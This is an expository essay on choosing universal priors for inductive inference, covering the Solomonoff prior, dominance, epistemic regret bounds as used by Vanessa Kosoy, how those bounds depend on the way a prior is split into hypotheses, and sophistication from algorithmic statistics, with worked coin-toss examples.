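# Epistemic regret bounds as criteria for choosing universal priors

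## What is a universal prior, and why must one be chosen?

In the theory of inductive inference, a universal prior is a set of starting weights on hypotheses, designed to let a learner succeed in any environment from a very wide class, usually every environment that a computer program could simulate. An epistemic regret bound limits how much worse such a learner predicts than one that knows the true hypothesis from the outset. Infinitely many universal priors exist, and these bounds offer one way to compare them. The term "epistemic regret bound" comes from forum posts by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Most of the mathematics goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for predicting how a sequence continues from the lengths of the programs that can produce it.

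Most problems of learning from experience can be framed as sequence prediction. For example, a system that labels photographs as cats or dogs receives a sequence of alternating photographs and labels, and has to predict the next label. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue on these grounds that a general theory of induction needs to cover only sequences.

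### Predicting one observation at a time

A learner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. Before each bit, it states a probability for 0 and for 1, then it sees the bit and revises its beliefs. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor as a rule that turns any finite string of past bits into a probability distribution over the next bit.

A Bayesian learner builds its predictor out of hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a probability distribution over observation sequences that the learner treats as possibly true, so it assigns a probability μ(x) to every finite string x. The prior is the list of weights w(1), w(2), w(3) and so on that the learner gives its hypotheses before any observation. All the weights are positive and they add up to at most 1. The learner predicts from the mixture, which is the weighted average of all the hypotheses:

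ξ(x) = w(1)·μ₁(x) + w(2)·μ₂(x) + w(3)·μ₃(x) + …

To predict the next bit, the learner divides the mixture's probability for the string with that bit added by its probability for the string so far. Equivalently, the learner can keep a weight for each hypothesis and update the weights by Bayes' rule. After each observation, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

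The usual score for such predictions is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/1,000 gives about ten bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence and logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over a string x is −log ξ(x).

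In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. Nothing favours one hypothesis over the other, so each gets weight 1/2. Suppose the tosses come up heads, heads, tails. Before the first toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. After the first head, the weight of the 2/3 hypothesis becomes 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and that of the 1/3 hypothesis becomes 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 2/3 and 1/3. The same calculation updates the weights after each of the other two tosses.

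| Toss | Weight on the heads-heavy coin before | Probability of heads | Outcome | Log loss (bits) | Weight on the heads-heavy coin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | heads | 1.00 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/9 | heads | 0.85 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 3/5 | tails | 1.32 | 2/3 |

The losses add up to 3.17 bits, which is −log₂(1/9), where 1/9 is the probability the mixture assigned to the whole string at the start. The tail adds more loss than either head because by then the learner expected heads. It also exactly cancels the effect of the second head, so the weight falls back to 2/3.

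### Why the starting weights matter

Bayes' rule determines how to update the weights on hypotheses, but not what the initial weights should be. With two coins, equal weights look like the only sensible choice, but infinitely many hypotheses can't have equal positive weights because the weights would add up to infinity. Hutter also discusses a different problem with spreading weight evenly over a continuous quantity. A prior that is even over a coin's bias θ is uneven over the square root of θ, and the problem gives no reason to treat one evenly rather than the other.

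A badly chosen prior can also make a true statement unlearnable. Suppose each raven is black with an unknown probability θ, and the learner spreads its prior evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1, as Bayes and Laplace did. The value θ = 1 then has zero weight, and no evidence can raise it. Hutter calculates that after seeing n black ravens from a population of N, the learner assigns a probability of (n+1)/(N+1) to the claim that all N are black. After a thousand black ravens from a population of a million, that probability is about 0.1 per cent. If the learner instead puts half of its prior weight on θ = 1 and spreads the rest evenly, the probability after the same thousand ravens is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 per cent, even for an infinite population.

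The repair works because someone thought of θ = 1 in advance. There are similar reasons to single out other values, such as 1/2 for a fair coin or 1/6 for a fair die. Hutter avoids adding such values case by case by giving positive weight to every value of θ that a program can compute.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's proposal applies the same idea to regularities of every kind. Its hypotheses are all the probability distributions over sequences that some program can compute, including biased coins, the digits of π and any weather model that runs on a computer. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be listed, and even an infinite list can be given positive weights with a finite sum. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations, which suggests giving every hypothesis a positive weight. Occam's razor favours simple theories, which suggests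 giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity relative to a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine output x. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical run of one million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. This is because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 can have a program that saves more than ten bits. The complexity of a hypothesis is the complexity of the code that specifies it.

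The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can detect where each program ends.

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) offered four models of induction with few rigorous results. One of them worked directly from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print the sequence of interest. The modern version feeds the machine random coin flips as its program and computes the probability that its output starts with x. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2 to the power −ℓ, so short programs dominate the result. Hutter reports that this probability agrees with the weighted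 mixture up to a constant factor. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more, so the theory must allow hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Leonid Levin worked out the framework for this around 1970, and Hutter says readers who find it uncomfortable can ignore it without loss.

A mixture has one property on which almost everything else rests. Each term in the weighted sum is zero or positive, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

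ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x) for every string x and every hypothesis μ.

The mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one of its hypotheses gives it, a property called dominance. The fraction is the hypothesis's weight. In the coin example, the heads-heavy hypothesis had weight 1/2 and gave the string heads, heads, tails a probability of 4/27, so the mixture had to give it at least 2/27. It gave 3/27. For the Solomonoff prior, the guaranteed fraction is 2 to the power −K(μ), so if the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, the mixture gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its true probability. This fraction is tiny, but it does not shrink as observations accumulate. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* uses the dominance inequality as the central ingredient in its proof that the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities.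 The regret theorem also follows from the inequality in one line.

"Universal" therefore has a limited meaning, because the guarantee covers only the hypotheses in the class. Sterkenburg points out that regarding the class of computable hypotheses as truly universal means assuming that nature produces only computable processes, which is hard to check. He cites the statistician Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that computability restricts statisticians but not, as far as he knew, nature. Even so, the assumption is much weaker than any made in ordinary statistical practice, where a model might allow only for biased coins.

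### Many universal priors, none of them computable

Dominance needs only a positive weight on every hypothesis, and infinitely many weightings satisfy this. For example, if the hypotheses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, hypothesis i can have weight 1/(i(i+1)). These weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the mixture dominates every hypothesis on the list, just as Solomonoff's does. But the two priors can assign very different weights to the same hypothesis. The formula gives hypothesis number 1,000,000 about one part in a trillion, almost the same as its neighbours. The Solomonoff prior gives it far more weight than most of its neighbours, because a round number has a short description. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accordingly defines a universal mixture for a whole family of weightings and reserves Solomonoff's name for the one based on Kolmogorov complexity.

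The Solomonoff prior is a family of priors, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, but a constant of 100 bits can multiply or divide a hypothesis's weight by 2¹⁰⁰. Other priors use different formulas. The forum article *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights a hypothesis by the probability of sampling it, while Solomonoff's prior uses the length of its shortest encoding. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior depends on a program's running time as well as its length.

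The predictions of the Solomonoff prior also cannot be computed, which Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, call its main drawback. Any predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences has the same problem, by an argument that Hilary Putnam devised in the 1960s against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic and that Sterkenburg presents. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor at each step and prints a bit to which it assigns probability at most 1/2. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step of a computable sequence, while a predictor that used the program itself would lose nothing. Hence no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. The Solomonoff mixture does, so it cannot be computable.

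According to the abstract of Solomonoff's 2009 paper on algorithmic probability, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, incomputability is no obstacle to practical prediction. The usual advice is to treat his method as a gold standard and approximate it. Sterkenburg's reply seems to me stronger. By Putnam's argument, any approximation that runs on a computer loses the universal guarantee. Every computable method also counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and cut-off, so the advice rules nothing out. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, turns this into a dilemma. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of machine by noting that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, and they answer the worry about incomputability by pointing to approximations. As Sterkenburg explains, they cannot give both answers, because two computable approximations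 need not converge to each other.

### Richness and feasibility

Anyone who wants to use a universal prior therefore has to choose one, and needs criteria beyond the requirement that every hypothesis get positive weight. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of her research programme, Kosoy describes the prior she would want, which she calls a frugal universal prior. It would favour hypotheses that are simpler to describe, and it would also have to meet two further demands that are in tension with each other.

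Richness means that the prior covers sophisticated models of the real world. Feasibility means that a learner can use the prior with a realistic amount of experience (statistical feasibility) and limited computation (computational feasibility). Kosoy suggests polynomial time as the computational standard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of its input size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n³ is one million, whereas searching all 2ⁿ strings of that length takes more than 10³⁰ steps.

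Kosoy sets requirements for agents that act as well as predict. For each hypothesis in the prior, an algorithm should find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the history and the hypothesis's description. She also asks for a feasible learning algorithm with a good regret bound, at least in environments without traps, which are actions that cause irreversible damage.

Each prior she surveys is either intractable or practical only for simple worlds. Limiting the time or memory that programs may use makes the predictions of Solomonoff's prior computable, but they typically stay intractable. The plain method of running every program up to 100 bits long already involves about 10³⁰ programs. Other priors cover only small Markov decision processes, which are worlds with a short list of states in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken.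 An agent can learn in polynomial time if the world has no traps. But the learning time grows with the number of states, and a world of just 100 objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10¹⁰⁰ states.

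## What does an epistemic regret bound measure?

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running page of short forum posts, Kosoy asks whether a learner with limited computing time could achieve an "effective epistemic regret bound" for a bounded version of the Solomonoff prior. This question is about prediction and is narrower than what she asks of agents that act. Her note does not define "epistemic regret bound", so the definition below is a reconstruction from how she uses the phrase's parts.

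In learning theory, "regret" usually means the gap between a learner's loss and the loss of a better-informed competitor. "Epistemic" appears in another note on the same page, where Kosoy distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness within a given hypothesis, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty between hypotheses. For example, uncertainty about the next toss of a coin known to be fair is purely aleatoric, but someone who doesn't know which of two biased coins is being tossed also has epistemic uncertainty.

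Epistemic regret is then the extra predictive loss that a learner suffers because it does not know which hypothesis is true. The competitor, or reference predictor, knows the true hypothesis μ but not how the random events will turn out. If the learner predicts from the mixture ξ, its regret on a string x is the difference between the two log losses:

regret on x = −log ξ(x) − (−log μ(x)) = log( μ(x)/ξ(x) )

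Kosoy's note fits this reading. She discusses how large the regret bound would be for particular true hypotheses and relates it to their complexity. The note does not make clear which loss she means. Log loss is the natural candidate because the classical theorem about Solomonoff's method uses it.

### From dominance to a bound

In the two-coin example from the previous section, suppose the heads-heavy coin was the true one. The reference predictor assigns heads a probability of 2/3 on every flip.

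| Toss | Outcome | Learner's loss (bits) | Reference predictor's loss (bits) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1.000 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| 2 | heads | 0.848 | 0.585 | 0.263 |
| 3 | tails | 1.322 | 1.585 | −0.263 |
| Total | | 3.170 | 2.755 | 0.415 |

Most of the learner's loss is unavoidable, since even the reference predictor loses 2.755 bits. The learner does better than the reference predictor on the third toss because the learner was less confident of heads. Regret can therefore be negative on a single step, or even on a whole string.

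Dominance limits how large the total can get. If w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x). Dividing both sides by w·ξ(x) gives μ(x)/ξ(x) ≤ 1/w. Taking logarithms then gives the bound:

regret on x ≤ log(1/w)

In the coin example w is 1/2, so the regret cannot exceed one bit. The bound holds for every string of any length. The observations need not be independent, and the process can change over time, but the true process must be one of the learner's hypotheses, a condition learning theorists call realizability.

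Under the Solomonoff prior, w is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true hypothesis, so the bound is K bits. If the shortest program for a weather model is 5,000 bits long, a learner that starts with no knowledge of the weather loses at most 5,000 bits more than a forecaster who had the model from the start. A predictor with a log loss of L bits on a string can compress the string to about L bits, so the learner's compressed record of the weather is at most about 5,000 bits longer than the forecaster's, which is the space needed to write the model at the top of the file.

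Bayes' rule turns the inequality into an exact equation. After the learner sees x, its weight on the true hypothesis is w·μ(x)/ξ(x). This is the old weight multiplied by the same ratio that appears in the definition of regret, so

regret on x = log( weight on the truth after x / weight on the truth before x )

In the coin example, the weight rose from 1/2 to 2/3, a factor of 4/3, and the base-2 logarithm of 4/3 is 0.415. Each bit of regret corresponds to one doubling of the learner's weight on the truth. A weight that starts at 1/1,024 can double only ten times before it reaches 1.

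### Expected regret, step by step

A string can be unusually kind or unusually cruel to a learner, so most theorems concern expected regret, the average over the strings that the true hypothesis would generate. This average is a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes, it is

D(p‖q) = the sum over outcomes a of p(a)·log( p(a)/q(a) )

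The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the average extra log loss from predicting with q when outcomes follow p. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, so no predictor can beat the true probabilities on average. On the first coin toss, the true probability of heads is 2/3 and the learner assigns it 1/2, so the divergence is 2/3 × log(4/3) + 1/3 × log(2/3), or about 0.082 bits.

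The chain rule for the divergence breaks the regret on a whole string into regrets on single steps. Because probabilities multiply along a string, the logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is a sum with one term per step. Averaging each term over what might happen next gives the divergence between the true prediction and the learner's prediction at that step. Averaging again over the possible histories gives the expected regret at step t, written E[d(t)], and the total is

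E[d(1)] + E[d(2)] + E[d(3)] + … ≤ log(1/w)

For the coins, the second term depends on the first toss. After heads, which has probability 2/3, the learner gives heads a probability of 5/9 and the divergence is 0.037 bits. After tails, it gives heads a probability of 4/9 and the divergence is 0.144 bits. The weighted average is 0.073 bits. The same calculation gives 0.066 bits for the third toss, so the expected regret over three tosses is about 0.22 bits. With more tosses, the learner becomes nearly certain which coin it has, and the expected regret approaches one bit, which is the value of the bound.

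The expected regret at each step is never negative, and its sum is finite even over an infinite run, so it must shrink towards zero. A bound on total loss therefore also implies that the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

A learner might have 1,024 equally weighted rules, each of which fixes the entire sequence. The true rule has weight 1/1,024, so the total regret is at most ten bits. The reference predictor loses nothing on a fixed sequence, so all of the learner's loss is regret. At each step, the learner's probability for the correct next bit is the fraction of surviving rules that predict it. If half of them do, the learner loses one bit and discards the half that were wrong, and 1,024 rules can be halved only ten times. A learner that guesses whichever bit has more weight makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving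 rules.

Randomness changes the loss but not the form of the bound. Suppose the true hypothesis is a coin that lands heads two times in three, and the learner gives it weight 1/8, with the other 7/8 spread over any other hypotheses. The learner's total regret is at most 3 bits, however many tosses it sees. Over 1,000 tosses, the reference predictor's expected loss is about 918 bits, so the learner's is at most about 921, an excess of at most 0.003 bits per toss.

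The same argument applies to learners that predict only part of what they observe, such as one that sees photographs and predicts their labels. The forum post *from slt to ait nn generalisation out of distribution* shows that the standard bound for Solomonoff's method still holds for such pairs of inputs and labels. The learner's hypotheses give the probability of a label given its input, so they don't need to model how the photographs arise. The post also derives error bounds for a computable version with limited resources. The dominance step works for any countable set of hypotheses, including programs that run within a time limit, provided the learner can calculate the mixture's predictions.

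### Expected, worst-case and Bayesian regret

Expected regret depends on which hypothesis is true. The two common ways to turn it into a single number for the whole prior behave very differently when the prior is universal.

Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the hypotheses in the class. For the 1,024 rules it is at most ten bits, since every rule has the same weight. For the class of all computable sequences it is useless, because by this measure no predictor can beat one that ignores its observations and gives each bit a probability of 1/2, which loses n bits in the first n steps. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so any predictor must give at least one of them a probability of 2⁻ⁿ or less. Some program prints that string and then zeros forever. On that sequence, the predictor loses at least n bits in the first n steps, while the reference predictor loses none.

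A useful bound for a universal prior therefore has to vary with the hypothesis, as K does. The weights add up to at most 1, and lowering the bound for one hypothesis by one bit requires doubling its weight, which may leave less for the others. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* refers to an argument that the Solomonoff prior gives the optimal prediction bound among all lower semicomputable priors. These are priors whose values a program can approximate from below, though there may be no way to tell how close the approximation is. The usual reason is that no such prior can give a hypothesis more than a constant multiple of its Solomonoff weight, so it can improve on the K-bit bound by at most a constant number of bits, the same for every hypothesis.

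Bayesian regret averages the expected regret over hypotheses, weighted by the prior, instead of taking the maximum. If the weights sum to exactly 1, this average is the expected regret when a hypothesis μ is drawn from the prior and a string x is then drawn from μ. The probability of drawing both μ and x is w(μ)·μ(x), and the overall probability of drawing x is ξ(x).

The mutual information between two random quantities measures, in bits, how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Its definition compares their joint probability with the product of their separate probabilities. For a hypothesis and a string, the ratio is

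w(μ)·μ(x) / ( w(μ)·ξ(x) ) = μ(x)/ξ(x)

The weight cancels, and the logarithm of what remains is the regret on x. Mutual information is the average of that logarithm over all pairs of hypothesis and string, so it equals the Bayesian regret. On average, the learner's excess loss in bits therefore equals the information the data carry about which hypothesis is true.

The data cannot provide more information about the hypothesis than there was initial uncertainty about it. That uncertainty is the entropy of the prior, the weighted average of log(1/w) over all the hypotheses, so Bayesian regret never exceeds the entropy. For the two coins, the entropy is one bit. For four hypotheses with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it is 1.75 bits, although the individual bound for each of the last two is 3 bits. The average is lower because those two hypotheses are drawn from the prior only a quarter of the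 time.

The Solomonoff prior has infinite entropy. Up to a constant factor, it gives each hypothesis at least as much weight as any computable weighting does, and some computable weightings fall off so slowly that their entropy is infinite. The entropy bound therefore does not constrain the average, even though each hypothesis still has its finite bound of K bits.

The mixture has the lowest Bayesian regret of any predictor. If the learner predicted from another distribution q, its average regret would rise by D(ξ‖q), which is never negative. This is a strong reason to predict from the mixture once the prior is chosen, but Bayesian regret is a poor guide to choosing the prior. The average uses the learner's own weights, so a learner that puts all its weight on one hypothesis has zero Bayesian regret, however absurd the hypothesis. Comparing priors requires the expected regret for each hypothesis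 separately. In her note, Kosoy also treats the bound as varying with the true hypothesis, since she suggests an extra penalty for hypotheses that contain a long hidden random string.

### What the bound leaves open

A limit on total regret does not restrict when the regret occurs. Suppose the 1,024 rules all begin with the same million bits and then differ in the next ten. The learner predicts perfectly for a million steps and then loses one bit at each of the next ten. With a different set of rules, it could lose those ten bits at the start. The bound does limit the number of bad steps. If the total is at most ten bits, the expected regret can reach 0.1 bits on at most 100 steps.

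Kosoy gives the example of a learner with the Solomonoff prior that watches a sequence of only zeros. It soon becomes nearly certain that the next bit is 0, but its confidence still dips at every position whose number has a short description, however long the sequence runs. At position 1,000,000,000,000, for instance, the hypothesis "zeros until now, then a one" is simple enough to have noticeable weight. A typical twelve-digit position takes about 40 bits to specify, so the learner's doubt there is far smaller.

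These doubts fade so slowly that Kosoy compares the rate to the inverse of the Busy Beaver function. That function gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it halts. It grows faster than any computable function, so its inverse grows correspondingly slowly. The total regret on the all-zeros sequence is still small, because the sequence has a very short program, but the learner has no computable schedule for when its last serious doubt will have passed. Kosoy, who is interested in AI safety, concludes that an AI system must keep access to its source of data. As failures become rarer, a long run without one can be mistaken for robustness even though another failure is still to come.

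Log loss also counts every step equally, whereas some steps may matter much more than others. A bound of ten bits is therefore less reassuring when one of the ten bad steps could be the only one with serious consequences than when all errors are equally minor.

Good predictions can guide decisions that do not affect what happens next, such as whether to carry an umbrella each morning. Suppose each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses the option with the lowest expected loss under its own predictions. Pinsker's inequality, which uses divergence to bound the difference between probabilities, then limits the learner's extra loss compared with someone who knows the true probabilities. With a regret bound of 3 bits, the expected extra loss is at most about 65 over 1,000 days and about 2,040 over a million days. The limit on the daily average therefore falls from 6.5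 per cent of the maximum loss to 0.2 per cent.

This fails when actions affect the observations. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) defines regret as the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best informed policy. An agent at a password prompt can have almost no epistemic regret but enormous decision regret, since it correctly predicts that each of its guesses will fail but never gets the reward. According to the paper, concrete convergence rates are probably impossible for agents in very large classes of environments. In prediction, by contrast, dominance keeps total regret finite for every hypothesis with positive weight.

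Low regret does not show that the learner has found the true hypothesis, either. By the exact equation, regret on a string is the logarithm of the factor by which the weight on the true hypothesis has grown, so zero regret means that weight has not changed. Suppose a learner gives weight 1/2 to "zeros for ever" and 1/2 to "a million zeros, then ones". After 1,000 zeros it has predicted perfectly but learned nothing about which hypothesis is true. Its regret rises to one bit when the two hypotheses first disagree, and that observation shows which one is true.

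If two hypotheses never disagree, the learner keeps both weights at 1/2 indefinitely and predicts every bit correctly. The bound for either hypothesis alone is one bit, but the actual regret is zero because the two are the same distribution listed twice.

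## Why does the bound depend on how a prior is split into hypotheses?

The one-bit bound for a distribution listed twice comes entirely from how the list is written. The bound for any prior can likewise depend on how its hypotheses are listed, because many different lists have the same weighted average.

Let A be the heads-heavy coin from the earlier example and B the other coin. Hypothesis C is that someone flips a fair coin out of sight to choose between A and B, then tosses only the chosen one. C is the average of A and B. A learner therefore makes the same predictions whether it puts weight 1/3 on each of the three hypotheses, 1/2 on each of A and B, or all its weight on C.

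| Weights on A, B and C | Bound on regret against A (bits) | Actual regret against A after heads, heads, tails (bits) | Bayesian regret over three tosses (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.415 | 0.22 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.415 | 0.15 |
| 0, 0, 1 | none | 0.415 | 0 |

The actual regret against A is the same in every row, because it depends only on the probabilities that A and the mixture gave to the tosses. The bound changes because it is log(1/w), where w is A's weight on the list. In the last row A has no weight, so the theorem gives no bound against it, even though the learner's regret against A cannot exceed one bit. Bayesian regret also changes, because it averages over the hypotheses on the list. If C is the only hypothesis, the reference predictor is the learner itself and the Bayesian regret is zero.

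Solomonoff's prior contains many cases like C. Some of its hypotheses come from other universal machines, and each such hypothesis is already a mixture of every hypothesis on the list. Moving weight from one of these mixtures to its components doesn't change any predictions.

In the discussion under *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, one reader objected that the split is therefore mere notation. If the predictions agree, the choice of what to call a hypothesis should not matter, and if the predictions are bad, the problem is the mixture. The post's author replied that the prediction error is the same but the provable bound differs. He had also claimed a practical difference, because a learner with all its weight on C can never revise its weights, but he withdrew the word "practical" since C revises its own predictions after each toss exactly as the mixture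 of A and B does. Another participant pointed out an exception: some variants of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that plans with a Solomonoff mixture, use the weights as well as the predictions. He thought this was arguably a defect.

The objection is right about learners that only predict. But it does not make regret bounds a valid way to compare priors, because two people with the same mixture and different lists of hypotheses will report different bounds. Kosoy accepts this, and has remarked that one can measure how well a policy performs under a prior without splitting the prior into hypotheses, but that regret depends on the split.

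### A template and a thousand arbitrary bits

Kosoy ran into this problem in a 2019 note on reinforcement learning. She wanted explicit regret bounds for an agent with something like the Solomonoff prior. Even after she excluded every environment with traps, the bounds were very weak, because the prior contains many families of hypotheses that share a program template P and differ only in a hard-coded bit string b.

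For example, suppose P takes 20 bits, b is 1,000 bits long, and the combined program prints b over and over. Each combination of P with a particular b has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings b, so the whole family has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰. The bound is 1,020 bits against a reference predictor that is given both P and b. Kosoy's remedy is to count the family as one hypothesis, the average of its members. The reference predictor is then given only P and has to learn b from the data, and the bound is 20 bits.

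| What the reference predictor knows | Weight of its hypothesis | Its total loss on the sequence, for a typical b (bits) | Bound on the learner's regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and b | 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ | 0 | 1,020 |
| P | 2⁻²⁰ | 1,000 | 20 |
| only the prior | 1 | the same as the learner's | 0 |

The learner's own loss is the same in every row. It is at most 1,020 bits, nearly all of it while b goes past for the first time. Grouping doesn't improve the learner, it makes the competitor worse:

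regret against P and b = regret against P alone + the extra loss from knowing P but not b

The last term is about 1,000 bits here. For a predictor this is small in the long run, since 1,000 bits over a million steps is 0.001 bits per step. But if b is the password at a prompt, an agent that doesn't know b needs about 2⁹⁹⁹ guesses on average, while one that knows it gets in at once. A learner can keep up with an agent that knows only that there is a password, but not with one that knows b.

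In the bottom row of the table, the whole prior counts as one hypothesis, so its weight is 1 and the regret is zero. This holds for every prior, so the bound gives no basis for choosing between them. Kosoy's stated reason for grouping hypotheses is that it makes competing with the reference agent feasible. That can't be the whole justification, because the easiest reference agent to compete with is the learner itself. The grouping needs a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the bound. A natural one is that the reference predictor should know the regularities of the world and be ignorant only of details that a learner would have to memorise.

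### Sophistication and the sophisticated core

Kosoy takes her dividing line from algorithmic statistics, the branch of Kolmogorov complexity theory concerned with what makes a model good for a single string of data. A string x can be described in two parts, a program Q and a bit string y, such that Q prints x when given y as input. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest Q among the pairs whose combined length is within a constant of the Kolmogorov complexity K(x). Kosoy calls that Q the "sophisticated core" of x.

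Koppel's *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* credits the measure to Koppel and Atlan and describes it as the amount of planning that went into a string's construction. A run of coin flips requires no planning. Its shortest description is the run itself, so Q can be "print the input" and y contains the whole run. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Koppel as saying that the description of a random string's structure is empty, so its complexity is high and its sophistication is low. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of a record of planetary observations, where Q contains the law of gravity and the settings for this solar system, and y contains the measurement errors.

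In the template example, Q is "print the input over and over" and y is b. Kosoy proposes grouping all hypotheses with the same core and measuring regret against the groups. Most of the family around P then falls into a single group, except for a few members whose b has regularities of its own. For example, if b is the first 1,000 binary digits of π, the sequence has a much shorter description and has a different core.

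Some strings, at the other extreme, are nearly all structure. Vitányi proves that for every length n some string has a sophistication of at least about n − log n − 2 log log n, which for a million bits is all but about thirty of them. Grouping helps almost not at all with hypotheses like these, because the reference predictor has to contain nearly all of the string's information. They may not matter much in practice. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, show that a string drawn at random from a simple distribution has only a 2⁻ᶜ chance of being atypical of that distribution by more than c bits, so coin tossing and similar experiments practically never produce highly sophisticated strings. They call it a philosophical question whether nature produces such strings some other way.

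The definition in Kosoy's note needs two additions to be usable. First, it must specify which string represents a hypothesis. This string must be what the hypothesis produces, such as its output sequence or, if it involves chance, a table of its probabilities. Using the text of the hypothesis's shortest program would put every hypothesis in the same group, because a shortest program is incompressible, like a run of coin flips, and so its core is always "print the input". Representing hypotheses by their output also fits Koppel's original measure, which was for infinite strings.

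The other addition is that Q must be total, meaning that it halts on every input. Vitányi shows that without this requirement, the sophistication of every string would be about zero. Q could be a universal interpreter, which runs any program it receives, and y could be the shortest program for x. Because the interpreter has a fixed length, the combined length of Q and y would always be within a constant of K(x). For Kosoy's grouping, this would again mean one core, one group and no regret. Vitányi's requirement excludes the universal interpreter because some of the programs it receives run forever.

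With that requirement in place, Vitányi finds that the measure gives the same amount of structure, up to terms that grow like the logarithm of the string's length, whether the structure is described by a finite set containing the string, a probability distribution, or a total program.

### How long is "within a constant"?

Requiring totality excludes the universal interpreter but still allows an interpreter with a time limit. Such an interpreter runs its input for at most T steps and prints zeros if the input has not finished by then, so it halts on every input. Its length depends on the hypothesis only through T, and a number like 10¹⁰⁰ is large enough for any realistic computation and takes very few bits to write down.

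Suppose the shortest description of a weather record is 6,000 bits long, with 5,000 bits for a weather model and 1,000 for the record's arbitrary details. Suppose also that the interpreter with a clock takes 300 bits. Using the interpreter as Q and moving the weather model into y gives a description of 6,300 bits. If the definition allows descriptions up to 100 bits longer than the shortest, this one is too long, and the weather model can be the core. If it allows 300 extra bits, the interpreter qualifies, and the sophistication drops from 5,000 bits to 300 or fewer. The reference predictor then contains a time limit but no information about the weather. Every other hypothesis whose shortest program runs within the same limit gets the same core.

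Sophistication thus depends on the allowance, usually written c, and can fall steeply as c increases. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) prove in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that for infinitely many strings, raising a large c by a fixed multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length, which is 750,000 bits for such a string of a million bits. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c, not a single number. In Kosoy's proposal, each value of c gives a different grouping of the same prior, and so potentially a different regret.

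The same paper gives a deeper reason to doubt that the core is what most people would call the structure of a string. Its main theorem relates the sophistication of a string x to the running time of a near-shortest program for x. The sophistication is close to the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long, with logarithmic adjustments to both the length and the allowance. Very short programs can run for longer than any physical computer could, so a string has high sophistication only if all its near-shortest programs take astronomically long to run. A long and intricate weather model that runs overnight on a large computer therefore has sophistication close to zero. Strings with nearly maximal sophistication encode answers to the halting problem, the question of which programs ever stop.

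According to *m-sophistication* (2010), Antunes and Fortnow introduced a variant of the measure, coarse sophistication, because of this instability. It adds the extra length to the score as a penalty, so no allowance has to be fixed in advance. Antunes and colleagues report the criticism that a slight change in the penalty's weight can produce the same jumps. They also describe a stricter version of the two-part description, in which a short total program must be able to recover the model from the data. This requirement is meant to exclude models that carry information about the halting problem instead of a cleaned-up version of the data. The stricter measure can give much higher values than the ordinary one.

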